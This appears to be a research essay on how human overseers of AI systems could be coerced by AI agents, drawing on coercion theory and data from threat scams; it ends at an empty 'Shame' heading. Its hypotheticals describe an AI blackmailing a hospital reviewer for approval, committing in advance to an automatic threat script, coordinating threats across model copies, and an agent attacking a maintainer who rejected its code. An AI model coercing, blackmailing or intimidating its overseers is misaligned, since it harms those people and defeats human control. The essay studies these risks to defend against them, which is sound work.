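# How vulnerable human overseers are to coercion and intimidation by AI systems

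## What it means to coerce an overseer, and why scams are useful evidence

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight of an AI system as supervision by at least one person, who can typically influence what the system does or the effects it has. Laws and company policies rely on this as a safeguard, because somebody is supposed to notice and step in if the software goes wrong. An *overseer* is a person with authority to approve, monitor, restrict or stop an AI system. Most discussion of overseers concerns whether they notice errors, and much less concerns what they would do if the system threatened them.

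Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with tools such as email and databases, asks a hospital reviewer for permission to edit patient records. She is about to refuse when a message appears beside the request. It contains a line from her private correspondence, a threat to send the rest to her husband and her manager unless she approves within ten minutes, and a warning not to contact anyone. She cannot tell whether the agent has the rest of the correspondence or any means of sending it.

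Sterz and colleagues list four things an overseer needs: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, intentions that fit the job, and self-control, meaning the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. The threat attacks the reviewer's self-control but leaves the other three intact. She can still press the button, she understands the request, and she wants to protect the patients. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, make the same diagnosis in *Secure human oversight of AI*. They treat oversight staff as possible targets for attackers and count coercion among the methods that security research usually neglects.

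The claim that someone else steers a coerced overseer's actions goes slightly too far. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* separates physical coercion, such as locking a person up, from volitional coercion, where the victim still has to act. An overseer under volitional coercion can refuse and take the consequences. Some people would, though we can't determine how many from a definition.

### Three oversight jobs

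A reviewer approves individual actions. Nobody can approve every step of an agent's work, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. The approver may not be a professional, because agents also ask their own users for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. An approver who gives in may simply click "approve", but she could also give in less visibly by approving a trimmed version of the request, passing it to a colleague who knows less, or changing the settings so that such requests no longer need approval. The Singapore document would let approval requirements relax once an agent has proved reliable, so a frightened approver who keeps marking an agent's work as satisfactory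 helps it qualify for looser requirements.

Other overseers watch activity. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers who use software agents follow an agent's reasoning as it works, pause or stop it, and review its output afterwards. A monitor gives in by failing to act on what she sees, for example by closing an alert as a false alarm or leaving an incident out of the weekly report. From outside, this looks like an honest miss, which is common. Ditz and colleagues add that a coerced overseer who can edit the logs can hide what she did. Any count of coerced overseers will therefore tend to leave out those who gave in by staying silent.

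Other overseers decide whether to shut down or restrict a system. In the air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), both front-line controllers and their supervisors may override the software's recommendations, disable a malfunctioning system, and call in technical teams. An overseer who gives in to pressure rarely has to refuse outright to act. They can ask for one more test, restrict only one tool, or leave the decision to the next shift, all of which are easy to defend.

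The EU's AI Act gives overseers of high-risk systems comparable powers. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that they be able to monitor the system, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also calls for them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, but it does not mention threats.

### Threats, lies and bluffs

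*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) classifies influence by how it works. *Persuasion* uses arguments and framings to make the target prefer the requested action, as when an agent shows a reviewer that its edits would prevent medication errors. *Deception* changes what someone does by giving them a false belief, for instance that the security team has already signed off. *Coercion* changes what someone does by threatening or imposing a penalty.

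*Intimidation* means inducing fear to get compliance, with or without an explicit threat. For example, an agent might mention the school a reviewer's daughter attends in the middle of a routine request. The agent has made no threat or improper demand, but the reviewer may approve the request out of fear. Intimidation is hard to classify under existing schemes because fear can work as both manipulation and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as getting around a person's capacity to reason, and lists appeals to fear and false urgency among its signs. It treats coercion as separate because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options.

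A threat needs *leverage*, which is something the person threatened stands to lose, such as a secret, a job or a relative's safety. The threatened act need not be wrong. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but it is wrong to use the threat of a report to force someone into a trial. An AI system with a duty to report staff misconduct would have this kind of leverage as soon as it was deployed.

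The most influential philosophical account of coercion is in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry summarizes in six conditions. They apply to the hospital as follows.

1. The agent aims to keep the reviewer from refusing.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim is that if she refuses, the agent will bring about something that makes refusing less attractive to her than approving.
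4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The six conditions don't require the agent to have the letters. A *bluff*, which is a threat that its maker cannot or would not carry out, can meet all of them. It is deception because the reviewer comes to believe something false about what will happen to her. It is also coercion because she approves to avoid what the agent threatens.

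Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a bluffed threat differs from an ordinary lie about something frightening. If L falsely tells M that N plans to attack him, L has lied about a danger. If L says instead that L will attack M, and M believes it, L may have committed an assault even if he never meant to attack. Anderson likens this to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. A threatener draws on real power, or on the record of others who carried out similar threats, which is why a mugger seldom has to prove anything. For an overseer, the practical difference between a bluff and a real threat is that checking can expose the bluff.

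Under Nozick's fifth condition, a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Most philosophers agree, though some use the word for the technique whether or not it works. The majority usage makes it easier to calculate a success rate, which is the number of coerced decisions divided by the number of threats. Kiener also notes that almost all theorists assume a person or group does the coercing, so some would deny that software can coerce. That dispute matters for assigning blame but changes little for the reviewer with ten minutes to decide.

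### How much direct evidence exists

There is almost no direct evidence of how people respond to threats from AI systems. Searches of computer-science preprints from 2025 onward turn up no experiment in which an AI system threatens a human participant, though psychology or medical journals may hold one that these searches miss. An obvious reason for the gap is that experimenters cannot defensibly inflict real harm on the people they study, as Akbulut and colleagues say of their own work, and a convincing threat comes close to doing so.

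Their experiments are among the closest to testing coercion on human subjects. The 10,101 participants made choices about public policy, investments and food supplements. About two thirds discussed the choice with an AI model, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics in half of those cases, and the rest read information cards. Nobody was threatened, and participants had little to lose beyond a small bonus. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), chatbots answered people's goodbyes with pleas to stay, which is a form of pressure, but people were free to close the window.

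Smith and colleagues tested coercion on overseers that were themselves AI models, checking requests against a written policy. Instructing another model to coerce these overseers raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points, while instructing it to deceive them raised approvals by 31.2 points. A language model has no marriage or salary to protect, so the small effect of threats is weak evidence about how people would respond. Laboratory tests of blackmail measure what models do but not how people react. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts one such test, which involved a fictional supervisor's affair and a planned shutdown.

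One real case resembles the reviewer's. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published an attack on his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual but believes it would work today against the right person. He had already rejected the code when the attack appeared, and the agent had no damaging secret to use against him. A maintainer who gave in would also have good reason not to write about it, so successful attacks may go unreported.

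### What scammers do to their targets

People face threats from unseen strangers every day in *threat scams*, which are frauds that demand payment or obedience to avoid a made-up harm, such as arrest. Complaints, surveys and bank records document these scams, which share four features with the reviewer's situation.

A ten-minute deadline puts overseers under time pressure because they can approve a request in that time but can't find out whether the threat is real. Deadlines are also common in oversight work, so a false one may not stand out.

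Isolation means the target has nobody to consult who might say the story sounds wrong. A scammer isolates a victim by demanding secrecy or keeping them on the phone, but an overseer working a night shift alone is already isolated.

Shame makes it harder to ask for help. To report the message, the reviewer has to show it to someone, which reveals part of what she wanted to hide. Even a person with nothing to hide may feel foolish for having taken a threat seriously.

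Perceived expertise is the target's belief that the other party knows more than she does about something, such as the law or what is on her computer. A scammer posing as a police officer has to create this belief with a badge number and a tone of voice, but a reviewer who has received good answers from an AI system for a year already holds it.

### Exposure, engagement and compliance

A threat passes through three stages. *Exposure* means it reaches the target. *Engagement* means she responds to the approach, whether or not she gives in. *Compliance* means she does what the threat or order demands.

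*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to an online tracker run by the Better Business Bureau. Forty-seven percent had not engaged, 30 percent had engaged without losing money, and 23 percent had lost money. The figures vary widely by type of scam. Among 200 people who reported a tax-collection scam, in which someone poses as the tax authority and demands payment, 15 percent engaged and 3 percent lost money.

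About 6 of the 200 people in the sample who were exposed to a fake tax demand complied, or 3 percent. Among the roughly 30 who engaged with it, the rate was 20 percent. Neither figure describes everyone who has ever received such a demand, because the sample includes only people who filed a report. Someone who hangs up after five seconds may not bother to report it, and someone who paid may be too ashamed, so it is unclear whether the sample overstates or understates compliance.

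The most common defence against a tax scam is to ignore it, which an approver whose job is to read an agent's requests cannot do. For overseers, the 20 percent payment rate among people who engaged therefore seems more relevant than the 3 percent rate among everyone who reported a scam, although those who engaged selected themselves and presumably found the story more believable than the 170 who did not. If those 170 had been unable to hang up and had paid at some rate *r*, the rate for the whole group would have been 0.03 + 0.85*r*. That gives 3 percent if none of them would have paid, and 20 percent if they were as persuadable as the rest. This range describes people who reported tax scams, and trained staff could fall outside it.

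### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The scam target and the overseer both deal with a remote party that makes a demand, sets a deadline, and may be bluffing. Both can comply in seconds, but finding out whether the other party is bluffing takes longer. When the overseer is an ordinary user whose AI agent asks for permission, she may be no better prepared than someone who answers a scam call.

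A professional overseer is better placed to resist coercion than a scam victim, because she has colleagues, may have training, and has an employer that can build obstacles into the job. The employer can require a *hold*, a fixed waiting period before a risky action takes effect, or a *call-back*, which means checking a claim through a contact route the claimant did not supply. It can also arrange *third-party intervention*, in which someone outside the exchange interrupts it before the person complies, as bank tellers sometimes do when a customer is withdrawing money for a scammer. Scam victims get such help only if a bank or shop happens to provide it.

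Other differences favour the threatener. An overseer cannot cut off the system she monitors the way a scam target can hang up for good, and she may face it again on her next shift. Her employer protects her but can also dismiss her, so the system can use her job as leverage. Much of the harm from a bad approval also falls on other people, here the patients, whereas a scam victim loses her own savings. That could make giving in feel easier, though a conscientious reviewer might find it harder for the same reason.

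The scam evidence is limited most by the fact that the harm in a threat scam is invented, whereas an AI system could threaten real harm. The scammer's warrant doesn't exist, and the victim can find that out by calling the real police station. But an AI system with access to the reviewer's email might really have the letters. Calling to check would then only confirm the threat, and her decision would depend on how much exposure would hurt her and whether her employer would stand by her afterwards.

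## Theory: how a threat changes a decision

On the simplest account, what the hospital reviewer does about the letters depends on three quantities. Let *q* be how much likelier she thinks the harm is if she refuses than if she complies. *H* is how bad the harm would be for her. *C* is what complying would cost her, including later discipline and the risk to patients, as far as she cares about it. A person who weighs costs complies when

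*q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 0.4, *H* = 100 and *C* = 30. Refusing adds an expected harm of 40 and complying adds 30, so she approves the request. If the security team then tells her that the agent has never had access to her mail, *q* might fall to 0.1, and she refuses because the expected harm of refusing is now only 10. She also refuses if *q* stays at 0.4 but her employer has promised an amnesty for anything a blackmailer reveals about staff, which might lower *H* to 40 and the expected harm to 16.

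In the opening case, she thinks the threat is probably empty and gives in anyway. With these numbers, she only has to believe that refusing raises the chance of harm by more than 30 percentage points, so she doesn't have to be very gullible to give in to a bluff.

Perceived expertise raises *q*, because trust in the system's answers carries over to its threats, and shame raises *H*. Deadlines and isolation keep her from correcting *q*. To see what a correction is worth, suppose *q* is 0.4 because she sees a 40 percent chance that the agent has the letters and would certainly send them if she refused, but not if she complied. If she could check first, she would refuse and lose nothing in the 60 percent of cases where it was bluffing, and comply and lose 30 in the rest. Her average loss would be 12 instead of 30, so the check is worth 18 to her. A deadline or an empty ward can make the check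 impossible. Shame can also prevent it, because she complies without asking if explaining the message to a colleague would be worse for her than losing 18.

### Making a threat believable

The inequality covers only the person under threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, adds the threatener through a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so most threats are somewhat implausible at first.

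InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of a column by Tim Harford, illustrates the difficulty with a bank robbery from December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of clear liquid on the counter with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it. A teller who thought this through could have refused, since throwing acid would only have got the robber a longer sentence. The teller handed over the money, and when police caught the woman on a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Harford points out that the money wasn't the teller's, which puts *C* near zero in the model, and that a small doubt about a robber's rationality can then be enough to make the teller comply. A reviewer hopefully cares more about patients than a teller does about a bank's cash, but few people have a settled idea of what an AI system would do when refused, so such doubts should come easily.

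A threatener can also make a threat believable without seeming mad. Schelling (1980) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat is meant to change the victim's decision, so carrying it out gains nothing once the victim has refused. The threatener therefore has to arrange in advance that he would carry it out anyway. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with someone else, or delegate it to an agent whose pay depends on following through. Each of these is a *commitment*, in which he visibly gives up his freedom to back down and leaves the victim with the last chance to prevent the harm. An AI agent with email access could write a script that sends the letters at ten past the hour unless the approval has gone through, and then give up its own access to the script. A reviewer who could read that script would have good reason to believe the threat.

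Reputation helps the side that has more dealings at stake. Schelling gives the example of a union that bargains with many employers and can say that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others. The reviewer bargains once, over her own letters, while copies of one model may work in hundreds of hospitals. If those copies acted on a common interest, exposing one reviewer would make their threats against the others more believable.

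A threatener can also break a large threat into small ones and carry out the first few to show that the rest will follow. The line of private correspondence in the agent's message partly serves this purpose, because it proves that the agent has at least that much of the correspondence.

### Why someone who cannot deliver is a poor target

A threat works only if the target can do what the threatener demands. Schelling lists devices that take this ability away. With a time lock on a bank vault, a robber gains nothing by frightening a clerk, who cannot open the vault until morning. Other examples are trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and university rules that stop instructors from changing a recorded grade.

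With a secret ballot, by contrast, a voter can still vote as the threatener demands but cannot prove it, so any punishment would not depend on the actual vote. In the model, *q* falls to zero. An overseer would get similar protection if the AI system could not find out which member of a panel had refused its request. Schelling adds that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats as well as limiting bribery.

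This logic supports requiring two people to approve an action, because threatening only one of them is not enough to get it approved. The same rule would backfire for shutdowns, where the threatener wants inaction and could get it by frightening either person.

These protections work only if the threatener knows about them beforehand. A threatener who has already committed to the threat may punish someone for not doing something she was never able to do. Schelling considers it better still to act before the threat arrives, because there is then nothing left to deter. The matplotlib maintainer's rejection stood, but the maintainer was attacked anyway, so acting first may protect the decision better than it protects the person who made it.

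### When the threat is real, or comes back

Checking lowers *q* only when the threat is a bluff. If checking confirms the threat, an amnesty that was large enough before may be too small. For example, if the security team finds that the agent has the letters and can send them, *q* might rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The expected harm is then 90, and the amnesty that lowers *H* to 40 still leaves it at 36, which is more than the overseer would lose by complying.

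Even then, the reviewer's decision depends heavily on what she expects to happen if she complies. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the harm has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. A threat therefore needs an assurance that complying will prevent the harm. If the reviewer puts the chance of exposure at 90 percent when she refuses and 70 percent when she approves, the difference, *q*, is only 0.2 and she refuses. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that students of international relations have neglected assurances.

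*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) uses the problem of assurance to explain why strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time: their targets often expect punishment whatever they do. That figure comes from governments, which can absorb a good deal of punishment, so it does not predict how often a hospital employee would hold out. The problem may be at least as bad for an AI agent that blackmails someone with digital files, since it can hardly prove that it has kept no copy.

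Complying also does the reviewer more harm if the threatener returns. Suppose each approval brings another demand of the same size with probability one half, and the reviewer would keep giving in. Her expected loss from the first approval is then 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, which adds up to 60. That is more than the expected harm of 40 from refusing in the original example, so she should refuse, provided she foresees the later demands. Giving in also creates new leverage, because she now has an improper approval to hide as well as the letters.

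*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) examines a threatener who cannot commit himself either to punish a victim who refuses to pay or to spare one who pays. He can carry out the threat only once, as with the release of a secret. If doing so would leave him worse off, he extracts nothing. If he would benefit and both sides know which round is the last, he will carry out the threat in that round even if the victim pays, so the victim won't pay. He then has no reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so he carries out the threat at the start and the victim never pays. If he would benefit but there is no last round, the prospect of further payments can keep him from carrying out the threat, and the victim may go on paying indefinitely.

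An AI system might well benefit from exposing a strict reviewer if a more lenient one would replace her. A reviewer with a permanent post could then end up approving its requests for years. In this model, fixed terms would protect the patients but not the reviewer, because the system would send the letters.

### When fear displaces weighing

This account assumes that the reviewer can still weigh her options while reading the threat. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, doubts that very frightened people do. He groups fear with hunger, pain and drug craving as *visceral factors*, states that feel good or bad in themselves and change what a person wants. People handle mild ones sensibly, as when a slightly frightened person takes precautions, but intense ones crowd out nearly every goal except ending the state. Attention narrows to the present, to oneself and to whatever would bring relief.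 Interrogators exploit this when they use hunger and lack of sleep to make determined people betray their friends.

This kind of narrowing would shrink *C*, because the overseer would stop considering the patients and next month's disciplinary hearing. Extreme fear can also make people freeze, and the effect depends on their job. An approver who freezes lets the deadline pass without approving anything, but an overseer who freezes when they should be stopping a system gives the threatener what it demanded.

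Fear can be added to the inequality as *F*, the immediate relief that giving in would bring, so that the reviewer complies when *q* × *H* + *F* > *C*. If *F* is 25, the check that lowered *q* to 0.1 is no longer enough to make her refuse, because 10 + 25 is more than 30. An hour's wait that reduces *F* to 5 isn't enough either if *q* stays at 0.4, since 40 + 5 is also more than 30. With both the check and the wait, the total is 15 and she refuses. The numbers are again invented, but they show how two sound remedies could work only in combination.

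Petty and Cacioppo's two-route model of persuasion offers an explanation between calm weighing and blind fear. People on the *central route* examine a message closely and compare it with what they already know, while people on the *peripheral route* rely on shortcuts and surface cues, such as an official title. *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports of the Social Security Administration* (DeLiema and Witt, 2021) applies the model to a threat scam. Emotion can affect which route people take, and some laboratory experiments find that people in an emotional state make poorer decisions. A frightened reviewer on the peripheral route still forms a view of *q*, but bases it on the system's fluent prose and its record of good answers. Proof that the agent has the letters would matter less to her than to a calm reader.

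Friestad and Wright's *persuasion knowledge model* describes the knowledge people can use to resist persuasion. DeLiema and Witt describe three kinds and apply them to callers who pose as Social Security officials, threaten arrest and demand payment in gift cards. Topic knowledge is about the subject of the message, in this case what gift cards are for. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, for instance that the real agency does not phone people to accuse them of crimes. Persuasion knowledge is the ability to recognise an attempt at persuasion.

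A trained overseer should have plenty of topic knowledge, and training could teach her to recognise a false deadline or a demand for secrecy. She would probably lack agent knowledge, because that requires knowing which files and tools the system can access. Training would help less against a real threat, because a blackmailer still has the letters even if she recognises the blackmail.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

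A wait that brings no new information is the clearest test of whether fear is driving a decision. In the simple weighing model, the wait changes nothing, because *q*, *H* and *C* are the same an hour later. If fear is driving the decision, the wait should help. Loewenstein suspects that high-pressure sellers and con artists insist on immediate action because they know that states like fear fade. The effect of a deadline alone can't show whether fear is responsible, because a deadline prevents both checking the threat and calming down. A bank's hold on a transfer can't show it either, because the customer can also use the time to phone a relative.

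Someone who weighs costs should refuse a demand once she knows the threat behind it is empty. But people with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless and still cannot act on that knowledge. If threats work the same way, telling a frightened overseer that the agent is bluffing may not be enough to make her refuse. Phobias are an extreme case, however, and most people who learn that a call from the police was fake presumably do not pay.

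The two accounts also differ on why vivid detail matters. Researchers had usually said that events which are easy to picture seem more probable, which would raise *q* in the model. Loewenstein argues that vividness also stirs emotion directly. An experimenter could compare two threats that people judge equally likely and equally harmful, only one of which names the school a reviewer's daughter attends. Both should produce the same compliance on the weighing account, but the threat that names the school should produce more if fear acts separately.

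The accounts also disagree about whether overseers can predict their own behaviour. If an overseer decides by weighing the consequences, she should be a fair judge of whether she would give in, because she knows her own secrets and how her employer treats staff. Loewenstein argues that calm people underestimate how visceral states will affect them. He cites a study in which most of a group of pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth. Most of them changed their minds, but only after labour began, and this included women who had given birth before. Labour pain is very different from a threatening message, but if fear misleads people in the same way, staff who are asked whether they would resist will give sincere but overly optimistic answers.

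## Reports and surveys from people targeted by threat scams

People who report a threat scam often describe what happened. In the United States, many of these reports go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, keeps for investigators. DeLiema and Witt used it to study callers who pose as Social Security officials. They closely read 600 reports from 2018 to 2020, selecting 450 from people who had lost money (victims) and 150 from people who had not. They also used software to count the emotional words in 209,344 reports and see which words were associated with losing money.

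### How the calls unfold

A recording tells the target that the government is about to suspend their Social Security number because of criminal activity, and to press 1 to speak to an official. The "official" who picks up accuses them of a serious crime. Callers threatened arrest in 312 of the 600 reports, mentioned drugs in 220 and money laundering in 165. Most gave a badge number and a case number, and had the target fetch pen and paper to write them down. When one target asked for proof, the caller told them to search online for a phone number, and the search led to the agency's real website. This feels like calling the agency back, but it doesn't prove that the caller works there, because scammers can make any number appear on a phone's display.

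Scammers told victims that if they didn't act immediately, they would be arrested and lose access to their bank accounts, often for nine years. Yet the scam could take many hours, as victims drove from shop to shop buying gift cards. They had time to check the story, but a constant stream of instructions kept them from doing so.

Once the target denies the accusation, the caller acts as if he believes them and wants to help clear their name. Some callers offered a choice between hiring a lawyer to fight the case in court and settling it over the phone through "alternative dispute resolution". One let a victim go home between purchases to feed the dog. DeLiema and Witt think this sympathy makes people feel indebted. A threat also needs an assurance that compliance will end the danger, and the sympathetic caller provides it.

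Callers forbade their targets to tell anyone, warning that if they did, the real criminals might come after them or the government would freeze their assets. Callers also said it was illegal to hang up, mute the call or put it on speaker. They stayed on the line throughout and coached victims on what to say if a bank teller or cashier asked questions.

Many targets who began to doubt the story then heard from someone posing as a local police officer, who told them to follow the supposed Social Security official's orders or face immediate arrest. Some targets thought the officer and the official were the same man. The officer seems to confirm the official's story, although the scammer supplied both. An AI agent that can send messages from more than one account could use one account to confirm what it told an overseer from another.

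Some people stopped complying because the demands became too implausible, or because the caller lost his temper and no longer sounded like an official. Often someone else intervened. A supermarket manager asked one customer why they needed six more gift cards, and the customer said they were for the children, as the caller had instructed. When the manager asked whether someone had told them to say that, the customer pointed at the phone and nodded. Police officers and real Social Security staff always told people who asked them that the call was a scam. But most of the reports mention no intervention by shop staff, even when the victim had visited six or more shops and spent $1,000 in each.

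Most of the 150 people who lost nothing seem to have recognised the scam from the start, but a sizeable group pressed 1 and gave out personal information before becoming suspicious. Those who lost nothing were more likely than victims to have hung up and contacted the agency themselves.

### What the reports can say about fear

Loewenstein's account of fear predicts that frightened people will comply even when weighing the consequences would lead them to refuse. At first sight, DeLiema and Witt's 600 reports seem to support this. Words such as "scared", "terrified" and "panicked" appeared in 63 of them, and 94 percent of those 63 came from victims.

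Three quarters of the sample were victims by design, however, so about 47 of the 63 people who used a fear word would have been victims even if fear were unrelated to losing money. The actual number was about 59. Thirteen percent of victims used a fear word in their reports, compared with 3 percent of the others. People who lose money also write about twice as much, which gives them more room to mention fear. Some difference probably remains after adjusting for length, but it depends on about four people who mentioned fear and did not pay.

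The larger word-count study found a slight effect in the opposite direction. With the length of the report and other factors held constant, each additional fear word was associated with 5 percent lower odds that the writer had lost money. Each additional word of anticipation, such as "immediately", was associated with 49 percent higher odds, each angry word with 41 percent and each word of trust with 14 percent. The software ignores context, so it counts "badge" as a word of trust even if the writer didn't trust the caller. It also counts "criminal" and "threaten" as both fear and anger, which may have hidden some of the effect of fear. People who stayed on the line also heard more of the caller's script, so they had more of it to repeat in their reports.

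Among victims, each additional fear word in a written account was associated with a loss about 5 percent larger. Fear may have led people to pay more, but it is equally plausible that larger losses left people more frightened when they wrote. Both studies rely on accounts written afterwards, when anger at the scammer may have replaced the fear people felt during the call. Neither study can establish whether fear makes people comply.

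The reports also don't give the scam's success rate. About 4 percent of the people in the larger sample had lost money, but the sample leaves out most people who get such a call, because they neither pay nor complain. DeLiema (2022), in *Government Imposter Scams*, cites a survey in which 46 percent of adults had encountered this scam within three months, which would be about 130 million Americans. The FTC database had about 303,000 reports of it by August 2021, roughly 12,000 of them from victims. DeLiema and Witt quote an estimate that only 4.8 percent of fraud victims report to the FTC or a Better Business Bureau. If that applies here, there were about 250,000 victims, or one for every 500 people exposed. The true rate is probably even lower, because the 130 million covers only three months of a scam that ran for years.

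### From answering to paying

How often people give in once they have engaged matters more for an approver, who has to read every request. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed 1,408 people through the Better Business Bureau's scam tracker and reported the shares who engaged and who lost money for several kinds of threat scam. The last column divides the share who lost money by the share who engaged.

| Type of scam | Reports | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, of those who engaged |
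|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax collection | 200 | 15% | 3% | 20% |
| Debt collection | 112 | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Tech support | 225 | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| All types, including offers and purchases | 1,408 | 53% | 23% | 43% |

Fake tax demands have one of the lower payment rates among these scams. Half of those who engaged with a tech support scam paid. In this scam, someone claims to have found a fault on the target's computer and asks for money to fix it. Victims may have thought they were buying a repair, which is easier to justify than paying to avoid arrest. An AI system would be using a similar story if it warned an overseer that a technical disaster would happen unless she approved its request.

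All these percentages are probably too high. The median loss was $600 among survey respondents, compared with $152 among people who reported to the tracker in general, so people who had lost more seem to have been more likely to take part.

In *Correlates of responding to and becoming victimized by fraud*, DeLiema, Li and Mottola (2023) compared threat scams with other kinds, using answers from 1,375 people who had reported to the tracker. People were less likely to respond to a threat than to an offer of a reward, and less likely to lose money to it. *Does One Size Fit All?*, a summary of the paper by DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), lists being a man, having a higher income and having a college education as risk factors for losing money to offers, but not to threats. According to the summary, people were more likely to lose money to threats if they thought the scammer looked official,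 felt lonely, had nobody to discuss the matter with, or rated themselves as good at handling money. The summary gives contradictory answers on whether financial literacy protects people from threat scams.

If circumstances matter more than who the target is, choosing resilient overseers will help less than changing their working conditions. *Mental States*, an analysis of 18 interviews with scam victims, distinguishes victims' existing characteristics, such as personality and experience, from the biased thinking and emotional imbalance that the fraudster reinforced during the scam. But many of these victims hoped to earn a little money, so they may have little in common with someone under threat.

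In the Better Business Bureau survey, 9 percent of people who already knew about the scam lost money, compared with 34 percent of those who did not. Knowing about a scam probably protects people, but the gap may overstate how much. People who paid a scammer have a reason to remember never having heard of the scheme, and people who hung up may count a vague suspicion as knowledge. To be protected this way, overseers would need to have heard of the particular threat, and an AI system could invent a new one.

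In the survey, a fifth of the people who engaged said that an organisation, such as a bank, had stepped in or tried to, and 51 percent of those people avoided losing money. The survey's figures imply a rate of about 58 percent for everyone else who engaged. The most likely explanation is that tellers and cashiers meet people who are already about to pay, while many of the others had backed out on their own much earlier. The 51 percent figure therefore can't show how many people the interventions saved, nor does it show that the interventions were useless. For threat scams in particular, DeLiema and colleagues report in their summary no link between an attempted intervention and avoiding a loss. Trials that give a warning or a delay to only some customers provide better evidence of the effect of interventions.

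### Time pressure

Urgency is common throughout the Social Security reports, and "immediately" and "time" are among the anticipation words most strongly associated with losing money. Survey respondents who engaged and lost money also agreed more strongly that they had been under time pressure than those who engaged but lost none, and the difference was statistically significant.

That survey question covered every kind of scam, including online purchases, where the pressure may have been a sale about to end. People may also recall more pressure after a loss because it helps explain what they did. Successful scammers quite likely hurry most of their victims, but it is much harder to say whether that is why they succeed, because unsuccessful callers used the same script.

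The evidence that time pressure by itself makes people comply is weak. People who spent hours buying gift cards were rushed all day, but the caller also stayed on the phone and gave them no chance to think or talk to anybody. A ten-minute deadline on a hospital ward is a different kind of pressure, and these reports don't show how people would respond to a short deadline if they were free to call a colleague.

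### Isolation

The evidence on isolation is the strongest of the four, partly because some of it is specific to threat scams. Loneliness was associated with both responding to a threat and losing money to it, and having nobody to discuss the threat with was associated with losing money. For scams that offer a reward, the risk factor was instead choosing not to discuss the offer. In the Social Security reports, many people were on the phone for hours until they told a relative or friend what was happening, which ended the scam. One called a sister, who had just seen the scam on the news.

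Even here the direction of cause is uncertain. A victim whose caller forbade them to speak to anyone could truthfully report having nobody to consult, and losing money to a scammer might make a person lonely. The difference in loneliness across the whole survey was modest, with victims averaging 4.5 and the others 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9. The finding about having nobody to consult applies more directly to an overseer on a night shift than the finding about loneliness does, because she need not be a lonely person.

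Fraudsters in India use an extreme version of this method called "digital arrest". They pose as police or court officials over audio and video calls and hold the victim in a kind of captivity while they press for money. The victim is physically free to leave, and the supposed officer may be in another country. The Pioneer's *SC asks Union Gov to consider defining digital arrest in criminal law* (2026) reports that India's chief justice said the practice has elements of extortion and robbery.

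The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), a written reply to India's parliament, counted 123,672 digital arrests and related crimes in 2024, with losses of about 19.4 billion rupees. ThePrint's *After 465% spike in 2024, MHA data shows digital arrest scams are* (2026) gives 17,264 cases for 2025, with losses of 6.44 billion rupees, and quotes an official who credits awareness campaigns for the fall. But the ministry had already reported 17,718 incidents to parliament for January and February 2025 alone, more than the later figure for the whole year. The government must therefore have changed what it counts, so the apparent fall of 86 percent provides little evidence about the campaigns' effect.

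Digital arrest scams continue in India. Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026) reports more than 21,900 complaints from January to August 2026, with losses above 6.47 billion rupees, or about 295,000 rupees per complaint. The number of complaints in those eight months exceeds the revised count for all of 2025. The Week's *Karnataka lost Rs 312.5 crore in ‘digital arrest’ scam over three years* (2025) reports that cases in the southern state of Karnataka fell from 874 in 2024 to 293 in 2025, while total losses hardly changed. The average loss per case there nearly tripled, to about 4.9 million rupees.

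These totals show that thousands of people have obeyed a stranger on a screen who could not physically restrain them. They don't show how much the isolation contributed, because they record complaints and money but not how long each victim stayed on the call or whether anyone else was at home. With those details for a few hundred cases, a researcher could test whether victims who lived alone gave in sooner or paid more.

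### Shame

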